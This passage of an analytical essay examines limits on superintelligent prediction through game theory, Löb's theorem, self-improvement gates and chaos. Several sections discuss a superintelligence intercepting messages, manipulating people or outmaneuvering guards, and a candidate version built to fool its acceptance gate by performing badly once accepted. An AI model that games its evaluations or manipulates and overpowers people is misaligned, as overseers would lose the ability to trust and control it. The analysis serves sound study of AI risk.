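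If both players have even a slight preference, each makes a definite choice, and no pair of definite choices suits both. Both forecasts can therefore be right only if at least one player randomises, which a perfectly rational player does only when exactly indifferent. B's forecast depends on the moves so far, and after any given number of rounds there are only finitely many possible sequences of moves, so there are only finitely many forecasts B could make. B's tastes come from a continuous range, so the probability that they make B exactly indifferent at any of those forecasts is zero. The same is true of A, so in every round at least one of them makes a bad forecast.

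James Jordan had used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead, under these assumptions:

1. Two players repeat a game forever. It is a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and all its equilibria require both players to use every action some of the time.
2. Before the first round, small random amounts change the payoffs, and each player learns only their own.
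3. The players see every past move and learn about each other from nothing else.
4. At every point, each player follows a strategy that is exactly the best one given their forecasts.

A player counts as having learned to predict if the squared difference between the forecast and actual probabilities averages zero in the long run, which allows occasional bad forecasts. The theorem is that if the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict. Play also never settles near a Nash equilibrium. Both conclusions hold whatever the players initially believe and however they learn.

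The proof for patient players is harder because they might follow long conditional plans that involve no randomising. Foster and Young show that if both players learned to predict, both would randomise in every round for long stretches. Each would again have to be exactly indifferent, which has probability zero.

Players who fail to predict each other may lose very little. A player who tosses a fair coin in every round has an expected payoff close to zero whatever the opponent does, and Foster and Young use this fact in their proof. The players' average behaviour may also look quite regular to an outside observer. If each player always responds to how often the other has played heads so far, the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium even though the players can't predict each other from one round to the next.

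The third and fourth assumptions would not hold for a superintelligence facing people. It might intercept its opponents' orders or read their messages, and so learn more than it could from their past moves. People also have habits, and the theorem doesn't prevent a machine from learning them. Two superintelligences that couldn't inspect each other would come closer to meeting the assumptions, but only if each insisted on an advantage of a thousandth of a unit.

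Foster and Young's later work suggests that this insistence on tiny advantages is what makes prediction impossible. Their 2003 paper describes nearly rational players, who form a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, test it against recent moves and replace it when it fails. These players choose actions that are close to the best, but not always the best. When they play any finite game repeatedly, they are close to an equilibrium most of the time. Two machines that tolerated small losses could therefore often predict the probabilities of each other's moves, if not the moves themselves.

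### Games that never end

In some games that two players repeat forever, a program can play a strategy that has a best response, but no best response that a program could carry out. A best response is a strategy that earns at least as much against a given opponent as any other strategy would. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) identifies which games allow this when each player's payoff is the long-run average per round.

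Such an opponent sets the player a series of tests. Each test is about one program from a numbered list of all programs, run with its own number as input. If the program stops and prints 0, the player must make one move, and if it stops and prints anything else, the player must make a different move. If the program never stops, either move is safe. The opponent doesn't know the correct moves in advance, so it runs the programs in the background for longer and longer. If it discovers that the player made a wrong move, it punishes the player in every later round.

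A player who passed every test would have sorted the programs that print 0 from those that print something else. No program can do that, by another diagonal argument. So every program that plays against this opponent eventually fails a test, and its long-run average drops to what it can earn under permanent punishment.

Dargaj and Simonsen prove that a game allows such an opponent exactly when some outcome of a round gives the player a higher payoff than their best reply to the opponent's harshest move would. The prisoner's dilemma, in which two people can each cooperate or betray the other, meets this condition. Rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies don't, because every move has a winning reply. In those games, a player who has the opponent's program can run it and win every round.

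In the games that meet the condition, even an omniscient player couldn't find a best response to another kind of opponent, because none exists. This opponent is hostile until the player first makes a particular greedy move. If the player first makes that move in round 9, the opponent is then hostile only in every tenth round, and if the player waits until round 99, it is hostile only in every hundredth round. The player always gains by waiting one more round to make the move, but does worst by never making it.

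These results hold only for games that never end. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a known program, a player has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of moves and can test them all in simulation. With 100 rounds there are about 10³⁰ sequences, so this method would be far too slow, but a best response exists and a program could in principle find it. A long-run average payoff is also unaffected by any finite number of rounds, so a player could lose every day for a million years without lowering it. In a real war the early rounds matter most, because a side that loses them may not survive to fight the later ones.

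### Tossing a coin

People can protect themselves from a better predictor by tossing a coin, which doesn't require the predictor's program, a comparable computer or endless time. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two equally valuable sites, and intruders can enter only one. The intruders succeed if they pick the unguarded site. If the guard goes to the left site with probability *g*, they succeed with probability 1 − *g* on the left and *g* on the right. Intruders who know *g* will choose the site with the better chance, so the guard should make the chances equal by setting *g* to 1/2. The guard then stops them half the time, whichever site they pick.

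The team can also guarantee a success rate of 1/2 by tossing its own coin. In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, the value of the game is the average payoff each side can guarantee whatever the other does. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with finitely many options has a value if the players may randomise. Here the value to the team is 1/2.

This calculation doesn't depend on the team's intelligence. A superintelligence could know the guard's habits, the exact value of *g* and, if he were a robot, his wiring diagram, and it would still succeed only half the time. If the guard had chosen by habit, the superintelligence could have foreseen his choice and succeeded every time. Flipping a coin therefore halves its success rate and takes the guard almost no effort. This supports Weisiger's point about enemies who vary their choices.

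The defence works only if the intruders can't learn the result of the toss in time. If a camera shows them the guard walking to the left site, they will go right. The guard also has to use a real coin or something equally unpredictable, because people who try to act randomly fall into patterns. In the early 1950s, Claude Shannon built a simple machine at Bell Labs that exploited such patterns to beat people at a version of matching pennies.

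A guard who misjudges what the sites are worth can also lose by using the wrong odds. Suppose the left site is worth 3 to the intruders and the right site is worth 1. If the guard goes left with probability *g*, the intruders' expected gain is 3(1 − *g*) on the left and *g* on the right. The guard should make these equal by going left three-quarters of the time, which holds the intruders to an average of 0.75. If he tosses a fair coin because he thinks the sites are equally valuable, the intruders can go left every time and average 1.5. Knowing the sites' values better than the guard does would double their average gain, even though they couldn't predict his tosses.

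### Two teams and one guard

Randomising guarantees a player the value of the game, but that value may be very low. Suppose again that the sites are equally valuable, but the intruders now have a second team.

| | Guard on the left | Guard on the right |
|---|---|---|
| One team, on the left | Guard stops it | Team gets in |
| One team, on the right | Team gets in | Guard stops it |
| Two teams, one at each site | Right team gets in | Left team gets in |

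Whichever site the guard chooses, one of the two teams gets in. If the intruders need to enter only one site, their chance of success has risen from one half to certainty, and they don't have to predict anything. The guard's coin is as random as before, but it no longer helps him because the intruders can attack both sites at once.

Repeated attempts can have a similar effect. If a single team can try every night without being caught, and the guard tosses a coin each time, the team's chance of getting in at least once in ten nights is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9 per cent. The guard could prevent this by penalising failed attempts, for instance by arresting the team.

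A superintelligence might therefore gain more from a second team than from a better model of the guard. It might hire people, build robots or find a third, unwatched entrance. The defenders can also change the game by posting a second guard or moving everything valuable to one site. The winner may be whoever has the resources to make the next change, so the contest again depends on material means as well as knowledge.

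### Foresight in the game of Chicken

In matching pennies, a player who could foresee the other's choice would win every round. In some other games, a player does worse if the opponent knows the player has this ability. The political scientist Steven Brams called this the paradox of omniscience and discussed it in *Superior Beings* (1983), which applies game theory to questions about God.

His example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with A's first in each pair:

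| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A drives on** | 4, 2 | −100, −100 |

Suppose A can foresee B's choice, and B knows this. If B decides to swerve, A will drive on and B will get 2. If B decides to drive on, A will foresee this and swerve, because A gets 2 by swerving and −100 by driving on, and B will get 4. So B drives on and gets more than A, even if B has no foresight.

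A could avoid this by keeping the ability secret, since B would then have to worry that A might not swerve. A could also commit itself first, for example by throwing its steering wheel out of the window in B's view. B would then have to swerve, and A would get 4 without foreseeing anything. A government that knew a superintelligence could read its intentions might use B's tactic and bind itself to retaliate, expecting the machine to notice and back down. This would fail if the machine had committed itself first or did not mind the retaliation.

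B's tactic also works only if A's predictions are extremely reliable. Let *e* be the chance that A predicts B's choice wrongly, and suppose A always acts on its prediction. B's expected payoff is 4(1 − e) − 100e if it drives on and 2(1 − e) + 3e if it swerves. Driving on is better only when *e* is below 2/105, or about 1.9 per cent. If A is wrong 5 per cent of the time, B should swerve, and A will average 3.95. If A is never wrong, B should drive on, and A will get 2.

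## What a machine cannot know about itself, and whether it matters for strategy

A machine might know what its program is, what that program will do, or whether its own reasoning is reliable, and it can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. It can have a complete copy of its program, but it can't have a general method for predicting its own output in advance, and it can prove its own reliability only in part.

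### A program that prints itself

It may seem that nothing can contain a complete description of itself, because the description would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever. Programs avoid this by using one piece of text twice, as in this instruction:

Write out the next words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the next words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

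Anyone who follows the instruction writes the quoted words once without quotation marks and once with them, which reproduces the whole instruction. A quine is a program that prints its own text, and programmers can write one in any ordinary programming language. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) recount in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that John von Neumann arrived at a similar arrangement in the late 1940s, when he asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. His machine carried a description of itself on a tape.

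Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, generalises the trick. Let *f* be any mechanical procedure that turns the text of one program into the text of another. Then some program *e* behaves exactly like *f*(*e*), or

φₑ = φ_f(e),

where φₑ is the function that program *e* computes. For example, *f* might turn any text into a program that prints the number of characters in that text. The theorem then gives us a program that prints its own length. Since *f* can be any such procedure, a programmer can write any program as if it already had its own text, and the program can then measure that text, simulate it or send it to a rival.

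Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that present language models have this kind of complete access to themselves. A superintelligence might have it, perhaps by reading its own files. But reading a program's text can leave a lot unknown, as the short program that searches for twin primes showed.

### Predicting one's own output

Suppose somebody claims to have a method that can work out any yes-or-no program's answer from its text. By the recursion theorem, there is a program that obtains its own text, applies the method to it and gives the opposite answer. The method is wrong about that program, much as H was wrong about *q* in the halting problem.

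Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, proves a version with a time limit. He imagines deciders that answer yes-or-no questions within a time limit, *T*, with silence counting as no. He uses another diagonal argument to show that any general method for working out the deciders' answers must sometimes take longer than *T*, though a slower method can still work.

Lloyd's theorem shows only that a method that can predict every decider's decisions will sometimes be slow. This is weaker than his conclusion that "You can't short cut the decision making process". For example, if a program counts to a billion and then answers no, anyone who reads it can predict the answer without counting.

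A simpler limit is that a machine can't run a complete step-by-step simulation of its own decision as part of making that decision. If the decision takes *t* steps, the simulation also takes at least *t* steps, and using its result takes at least one more. The decision would then take at least *t* + 1 steps, which contradicts the assumption that it takes *t*. Faster hardware doesn't help, because it speeds up the decision and the simulation equally. A shortcut that predicted the decision in fewer steps would help, but it would also make the longer calculation unnecessary. If a chess program could find out in one second which move it would choose after a minute, it could play that move after one second.

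Rough self-prediction is still possible. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers trained language models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Critics replied that models generally predict similar models better, and that a model is most similar to itself.

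*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test that uses sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. One model writes a sentence at a low or high temperature, and several models, including the one that wrote it, try to judge which temperature was used. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models'.

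*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Researchers trained models to choose between options using random weights for the options' features, then asked the models how much weight they gave each feature. The answers correlated with the true weights at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for models without this training. Even a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variation. The models may also have learned facts about their preferences during training and recalled them without observing their own decisions. That matters for whether they can introspect, but an agent could plan just as well with an accurate stored fact.

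### Proving that one's own reasoning is sound

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent formal system of the usual kind can prove its own consistency. Martin Löb published a more general result in 1955. If □φ means "the system proves φ", Löb's theorem is that

if the system proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ.

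The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if the system proves ψ, then φ".

1. Suppose the system proves ψ. It then proves "if the system proves ψ, then φ". It can also check its own proof of ψ, so it proves that it proves ψ. Putting these together, it proves φ.
2. The system can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption, the system proves □φ → φ. So it also proves □ψ → φ.
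4. That is equivalent to ψ, so the system proves ψ.
5. By step 1, it therefore proves φ.

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is the false statement 0 = 1. A system that proved its own consistency would prove that it never proves 0 = 1. It would therefore also prove that if it proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove 0 = 1, so only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency.

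Partial self-trust is possible. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that any finite set of its axioms is consistent, but not that all of them together are. A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove any statement, including that it is consistent.

### The Löbian obstacle

These theorems could matter for strategy because an agent that builds a stronger successor wants grounds to trust it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. A tiling agent approves building agents much like itself, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

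Suppose a machine controls the gates of a dam, and its goal is to keep the town below from flooding. It acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It is considering handing control to a faster successor that follows the same rule.

1. The machine has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. It can't check each of the successor's actions in advance. A successor whose actions it could work out for itself would be of little use.
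3. It does know that if the successor opens gate 4, the successor will have proved in T that opening gate 4 is safe.
4. To conclude that opening gate 4 is safe, it needs the premise "if T proves that opening gate 4 is safe, then opening gate 4 is safe".
5. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this premise in T only if it can already prove that opening gate 4 is safe. The same is true of every other action the successor might take.

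The machine therefore can't approve the successor, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. The machine couldn't approve an exact copy of itself either, so the successor's greater speed isn't the cause. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine considering rewriting its code can't even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it already uses.

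The machine can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ and T₃ extend the sequence in the same way. A machine that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, and so on down to T₀. A machine that uses T₀ can't approve any successor of this kind, so the line of successors ends there.

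A machine that insisted on proof that its successor would share its goals might have to stop improving itself while a less careful rival continued. The lack of proof would slow down only machines cautious enough to stop. A machine that went ahead without proof might create a successor with different goals. The machine would have failed, but that might not help people, because the successor could be just as powerful and dangerous.

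### Trust without proof

One way around the obstacle is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the assumptions from which Löb's theorem follows. Another way is to limit the successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency* considers a successor that can only help prove theorems, and a machine that can rewrite only certain parts of its code. These limits make a successor easier to approve, but they also remove some of the power it was supposed to provide.

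*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces proof with probability. Its algorithm gives every statement in a formal language a probability and revises it over time. These probabilities serve as prices. If a statement has a probability of 0.3, traders can buy or sell a 30-cent share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices allow no efficient trading strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If it kept pricing "the *n*th digit of π is 7" at 20 cents as *n* grew, a trader could keep selling those shares at a profit. Assuming there is no quick way to predict the digits, the price has to approach 10 cents.

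A logical inductor can also price statements about its own prices, such as "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". At 40 cents the statement is true and buyers profit, while at 60 cents it is false and sellers profit, so the price of such statements approaches 50 cents over time. The inductor avoids contradiction because it remains slightly uncertain about its exact beliefs, including which side of 50 cents the price is on.

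The inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs. Roughly, for any probability *p*,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) is above p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that disappears in the long run". If the inductor learned that it would give a statement a probability above 0.9 after more thought, it would already give it about 0.9 or more, without repeating the thought. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that this works only because the inductor has limited-precision access to its later beliefs. The machine at the dam had nothing like this, because it accepted only proofs.

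Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It wastes computing power, doesn't select which questions to work on, and has its good properties only in the long run, with no useful estimate of how long that is. It also gives grounds for trusting only later stages of the same algorithm. A machine building a successor with a new design would need other grounds for trusting that successor.

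In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport look for such grounds for agents that choose the action with the highest expected payoff. They prove that, under certain assumptions, these agents have no reason to rewrite themselves. One proof assumes that an agent never gets stuck with a plan that no single change would improve when a better plan exists. They admit that this almost amounts to assuming the agent believes its own decisions are good.

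### Successors chosen by testing

Human institutions rarely ask for proof. A hospital appoints a surgeon because of her training and results, and voters choose governments whose decisions they can't foresee. Designers of self-improving AI have also moved away from requiring proof. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a "Gödel machine", a program rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile, but Zhang and colleagues report that practical systems have dropped this requirement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own code but judges the changes by external tests.

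*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on such tests. A gate is an automatic procedure that always decides whether to accept a proposed new version. For any gate, someone can write a version that works out the gate's decision about it, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. So every gate either accepts some version that isn't an improvement or rejects one that is. Keeping the gate's code secret makes such a version harder to write, but the version's author might still learn to predict the gate from its past decisions.

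A gate that accepts only versions proven to be good never accepts a bad one, but it misses infinitely many good ones. That may not slow a machine down much, because it needs only enough improvements to stay ahead. A gate can also judge versions by how they perform within a time limit, and it can do this correctly for every candidate by running each one up to the limit. The version that consults the gate is no longer a counterexample, because running the gate takes longer than the limit allows.

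A test with a time limit can also hide a loss of ability. Suppose a machine can solve ten tasks, but too slowly for any to count in the test. Each update makes it fast enough to pass on one task but unable to do another of the slow ones. After five updates, its test score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally running a longer test, which would reveal the loss.

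Choosing the best of many candidates can also mislead. If 100 new versions are no better than the old one, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 99.4 per cent. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, sets out what else we need to know before we treat a successor's score as evidence that it will do better in use. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system that sets a fixed limit on the total risk of error across all its changes. For example, if each of the 100 tests had a 0.05 per cent chance of a false pass, the total risk would be at most 5 per cent. Stricter tests also reject more real improvements, so a machine in a race might have to choose between speed and confidence.

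### Planning the next move

A planner needs to know what would happen if it took each available action, but not which action it will take, because that is what it is trying to decide. The general who compared attacking with waiting didn't need to predict her own choice. Some rough self-knowledge is useful, though. A chess player with two hours for forty moves should know whether she usually takes about three minutes a move, but she doesn't need to know her moves in advance.

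If a machine claims to know all its decisions before making them, either it is wrong or it has already made them. Not knowing them in advance needn't put it at a disadvantage. The guard who tossed a coin was protected by not knowing where he would go.

A proof about an agent's next action can cause more trouble. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) discusses what an agent should do when shown a proof that it will take a certain action. Suppose the agent always complies with such proofs, and a rival is sure to find and show it any proof that it will surrender. Then if there is a proof that the agent will surrender, it will surrender. If the agent's formal system can prove this conditional, then by Löb's theorem it also proves that the agent will surrender. The rival can find that proof and show it to the agent, which then surrenders for no other reason.

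An agent willing to defy such proofs avoids this trap but may fall into another. In the troll bridge thought experiment, it proves that crossing a bridge would be disastrous and so doesn't cross, although it could have done so safely. These cases of idealised reasoners show that great logical ability doesn't rule out a foolish weakness, but they don't show that a superintelligence would have one.

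### Promising future conduct to a rival

To make a promise, an agent needs to know only one thing about its future conduct, but its rival has to believe the promise. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before moving. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players might get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore gets more by betraying, whatever the other does.

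A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and betrays it otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 3 each, and a player who switched to another program would get at most 1. A more flexible program, DupocBot, cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the permitted length is large enough, even though each can cooperate only after proving that the other will.

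The reason is again Löb's theorem, in a version for proofs of limited length. Let φ be the statement that both programs cooperate. If φ has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so φ will be true. The theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Löb's theorem kept the machine at the dam from trusting its successor, but here it allows two rivals to cooperate safely without either having to predict anything else about itself.

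In practice, the rival also has to be sure that the program it has read is the one that will act, and that nobody will change it. When Duclaux and colleagues gave programs only partial information about each other, greater transparency led to more cooperation. If a superintelligence often rewrote itself, its promises would be hard to believe, because its successor might not keep them.

Threats raise a similar problem. Demski and colleagues note that agents who follow either of the two most popular decision theories won't carry out a threat that would leave them worse off once it has failed to deter. A rival who knows this can ignore the threat. An agent that follows an alternative called updateless decision theory does what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it would carry out the threat. A machine could also hand the decision to a simple device that it couldn't override.

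Being unable to promise credibly is a strategic weakness. A government that couldn't believe a machine's promise not to attack might sabotage the machine first. But perfect self-knowledge wouldn't solve this, because the machine would still have to convince the government. Elected governments have the same difficulty when they sign treaties that their successors may abandon, and they still make agreements, often with the help of inspections.

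### Delegating to copies

An agent that wants to be in many places at once could send out copies of itself. A machine that accepted only proofs couldn't approve even its own copies, but one that accepted good evidence could approve them based on what it knew of its own habits.

Demski and colleagues give an example of how this can still go wrong. An agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability *q* to choosing green the other time, green is worth 10*q* and red is worth 5(1 − *q*), so green is better only if *q* is above one third. If the agent puts *q* at 0.3, it will press red and may end up with $5 instead of $10.

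The agent can avoid this without an exact prediction, as long as it thinks its other self is more than one-third likely to choose green. Two copies in different places could solve the problem by sending a message or by agreeing on a rule before they separated. An agent that chose a single policy for both presses would choose green.

The copies would diverge as they learned different things, and a rule made in advance might not cover what they found. Delegation is harder for human leaders, who depend on officers whose minds they cannot copy or rerun. A machine could test one copy in a thousand simulated battles and apply the results to every copy that still ran the same program.

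But the copies would have the same blind spots, so they would be poor at catching one another's mistakes. The machine could add checkers with a different design, but it would know less about how those checkers would behave.

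## Chaos and measurement as limits on useful prediction

Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day two months from now, even though a forecast has no effect on the weather. The answer is a single yes or no, and it could matter a great deal to a general planning an attack. She can't know it because weather is chaotic: small differences grow exponentially, so a tiny error about the present becomes a large error about the future. This limit applies to ordinary events that people want to foresee, so one can't use the finite-knowledge reply to dismiss it as exotic.

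Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson base their argument in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written in 2023 for the research group AI Impacts, on chaos. They use "superintelligence" in a stronger sense than Bostrom does, for a being with as much thinking power and memory as we like, bound only by the laws of physics. If such a being can't do something, no weaker machine can. They accept that many tasks leave plenty of room to outperform humans, and they look for tasks that even this being would do badly.

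### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023) works through one such task in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. He reduces the game to a ball that bounces between three round discs on a flat, frictionless board. Suppose two balls approach a disc on parallel paths a tiny distance δ apart. They strike the curved edge at slightly different points, so they bounce off in slightly different directions. If the disc has radius R, the angle between their new paths is at least 2δ/R. By the time they have travelled a distance L to the next disc, the gap between them is at least

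(2L/R) · δ.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the gap by at least 5, so after *n* bounces it is at least 5ⁿδ. A gap the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 0.04 millimetres after eight bounces and 2.4 centimetres after twelve, which is more than the radius of a disc. One ball could then be heading for the centre of a disc while the other missed it. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

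### The prediction horizon

The prediction horizon is the length of time for which a forecast stays accurate enough to use. If the error starts at δ, becomes intolerable at Δ and grows exponentially at a rate λ, the horizon is

T = ln(Δ/δ) / λ.

In the pinball example we can measure time in bounces, which makes λ equal to ln 5, or about 1.61. If the largest tolerable error is 2 centimetres, the horizon depends on the initial error as follows:

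| Initial error | Horizon in bounces |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres, about the width of a hair | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres, a thousandth of that | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres, about the width of an atom | 11.9 |

Measuring a thousand times more finely adds only ln 1,000 / ln 5, or about 4.3 bounces. Doubling the horizon from 7.6 bounces would require measuring 200,000 times more finely, to much less than the width of an atom. Computing power doesn't appear in the formula. Heninger thinks a superintelligence might still predict better than people after eight bounces, if it designed sharper cameras or smoother balls.

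He treats the width of an atom as the finest possible precision because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how exactly an object can have both a position and a speed. For something as heavy as a pinball, the principle is much less strict than he suggests. Under it, somebody could still know the starting position of an 80-gram ball to roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which gives a prediction horizon of about 22 bounces. The vibrating atoms on the surfaces of the ball and the discs probably set a tighter limit. But his main point still holds, since ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces.

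### Two weeks of weather

Meteorologists have long estimated that day-to-day weather can be predicted only about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. At that rate, cutting the initial error to a tenth would add more than 16 days to a forecast. But a 2019 study cited in the paper found that cutting present errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics only to about day 15.

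Better measurement extends the forecast horizon less than the formula suggests because small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones. A mistake about one cloud doubles much sooner than a mistake about a storm system. If the first tenfold improvement in measurement adds four days to the horizon, the second adds two, the third adds one, and so on, the total gain stays below eight days however many improvements follow. Meteorologists call this limit the butterfly effect in the strict sense. Pinball has no such limit, so its horizon can keep growing slowly as measurements improve.

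Machine-learning forecasting models now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures, while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that these models succeed without reproducing the butterfly effect. When the researchers made smaller and smaller changes to the starting conditions, the models' forecasts drifted apart at the same slow rate. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a similar weakness in four recent models that give probabilities rather than a single forecast.

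Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the cause is that the training data leave out small, fast processes. They tested this on Pangu-Weather, which has four separate networks that forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The one-hour network came closest to the rapid error growth of a physics-based model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour network. In a simplified mathematical atmosphere, networks trained on every variable forecast the large-scale pattern about seven times worse than networks trained on only the large, slow variables. The successful models seem to learn how small processes usually affect large ones, without tracking the small processes and their errors. A forecaster can therefore do better by ignoring most of the facts, which an omniscient being could not do.

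Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. For 732 starting times in 2020, they used the weather that followed to work out which starting conditions would have given the best forecast from GraphCast, Google DeepMind's machine-learning model. Their changes to the starting conditions were about as large as ordinary errors in weather records, and cut the error after ten days by 86 per cent. In a set of 61 forecasts, useful skill lasted 27.5 days.

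This method can't be used to forecast next month's weather because it requires that weather as an input. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting conditions exist, and that large-scale weather may therefore be more predictable than meteorologists thought. Their own check weakens this claim. After four days, the changes to the starting conditions had cut GraphCast's error by 62 per cent but Pangu-Weather's by only 21 per cent, so many of the changes probably made up for faults in GraphCast. GraphCast also lacks the butterfly effect, so its forecasts can't show whether that effect limits how far ahead real weather can be predicted.

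*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) instead interprets the two-week limit as a limit on predicting the whole state of the atmosphere. The paper defines the horizon as the information a forecaster starts with, divided by the rate at which that information is lost. In pinball, atomic precision provides 27.6 bits and each bounce uses up 2.3, which again gives 11.9 bounces. Large planetary waves lose information more slowly than the atmosphere as a whole, so a forecaster who asks only about them can predict further ahead, but the general needs to know about the wind and rain in one place. People also want warnings of extreme heat, and according to *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026), it is unclear whether the new models' gains extend to heatwaves two weeks ahead.

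### From neurons to behaviour

If brains are chaotic, a superintelligence may be unable to predict people. Heninger and Johnson explore this possibility in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), which they offer as a starting point for discussion. Their claims differ a good deal in how well they are supported:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Single neurons and small networks of neurons can be chaotic | Experimental evidence, which also shows them behaving non-chaotically |
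| A simulated brain would stop matching the original within about a second | An inference, and only for whatever the chaos affects |
| Some important human behaviour is inherently unpredictable | A conjecture they call likely |
| People are therefore harder to manipulate | A conjecture that depends on the previous one |
| Nobody could emulate a particular brain on an ordinary computer | A conjecture that requires chaos at every scale from atoms upwards |

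The figure of one second is too short even by their own evidence. They report that errors in chaotic neurons typically grow by a factor of about 2.7 in less than a second. By the formula for the horizon, a simulation that began with an error of one part in a million could stay roughly accurate for up to 14 times that long. That is still too short to predict a person's decisions next week, but it might be long enough to predict the next sentence of a conversation.

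The step from unpredictable neurons to unpredictable behaviour is the least certain. A driver's neurons may fire unpredictably, but she still stops at red lights. Heninger and Johnson agree that much behaviour is predictable, either because the relevant parts of the brain aren't behaving chaotically or because the chaos averages out.

A superintelligence might try to manipulate someone by simulating them thousands of times and choosing the words that worked best. Chaos could prevent this from working. But con artists manipulate people without such simulations, and a commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that people are already easy for other people to manipulate. Heninger and Johnson suggest investigating how thoroughly people have brainwashed one another, but they had not yet done so. Influencing an election is even less demanding, since a campaign only has to shift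 the average voter slightly.

On brain emulation, Heninger and Johnson mention the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Scientists have known how these connect since 1986, but as of 2023 nobody had produced a simulation that behaved like the worm. They partly attribute this to a lack of funding. They also suggest that if brains need chaos for some of their abilities, a computer might be unable to match those abilities. Another commenter replies that chaos can't do anything useful for a brain that a random number generator couldn't do for a program. That seems right, and it means chaos is a much larger obstacle to copying a particular person than to building an equally capable machine.

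### Skill at long range

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, apply the idea of a horizon to strategy. They expect AI systems to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and much of science, where somebody can soon check the results. They expect extra skill to help less with long-term strategy, because beyond some point the world is so unpredictable that even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. An AI would therefore be more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. They also think that a scheming AI would face people equipped with powerful AI tools, so it would need to outdo the people and their tools combined.

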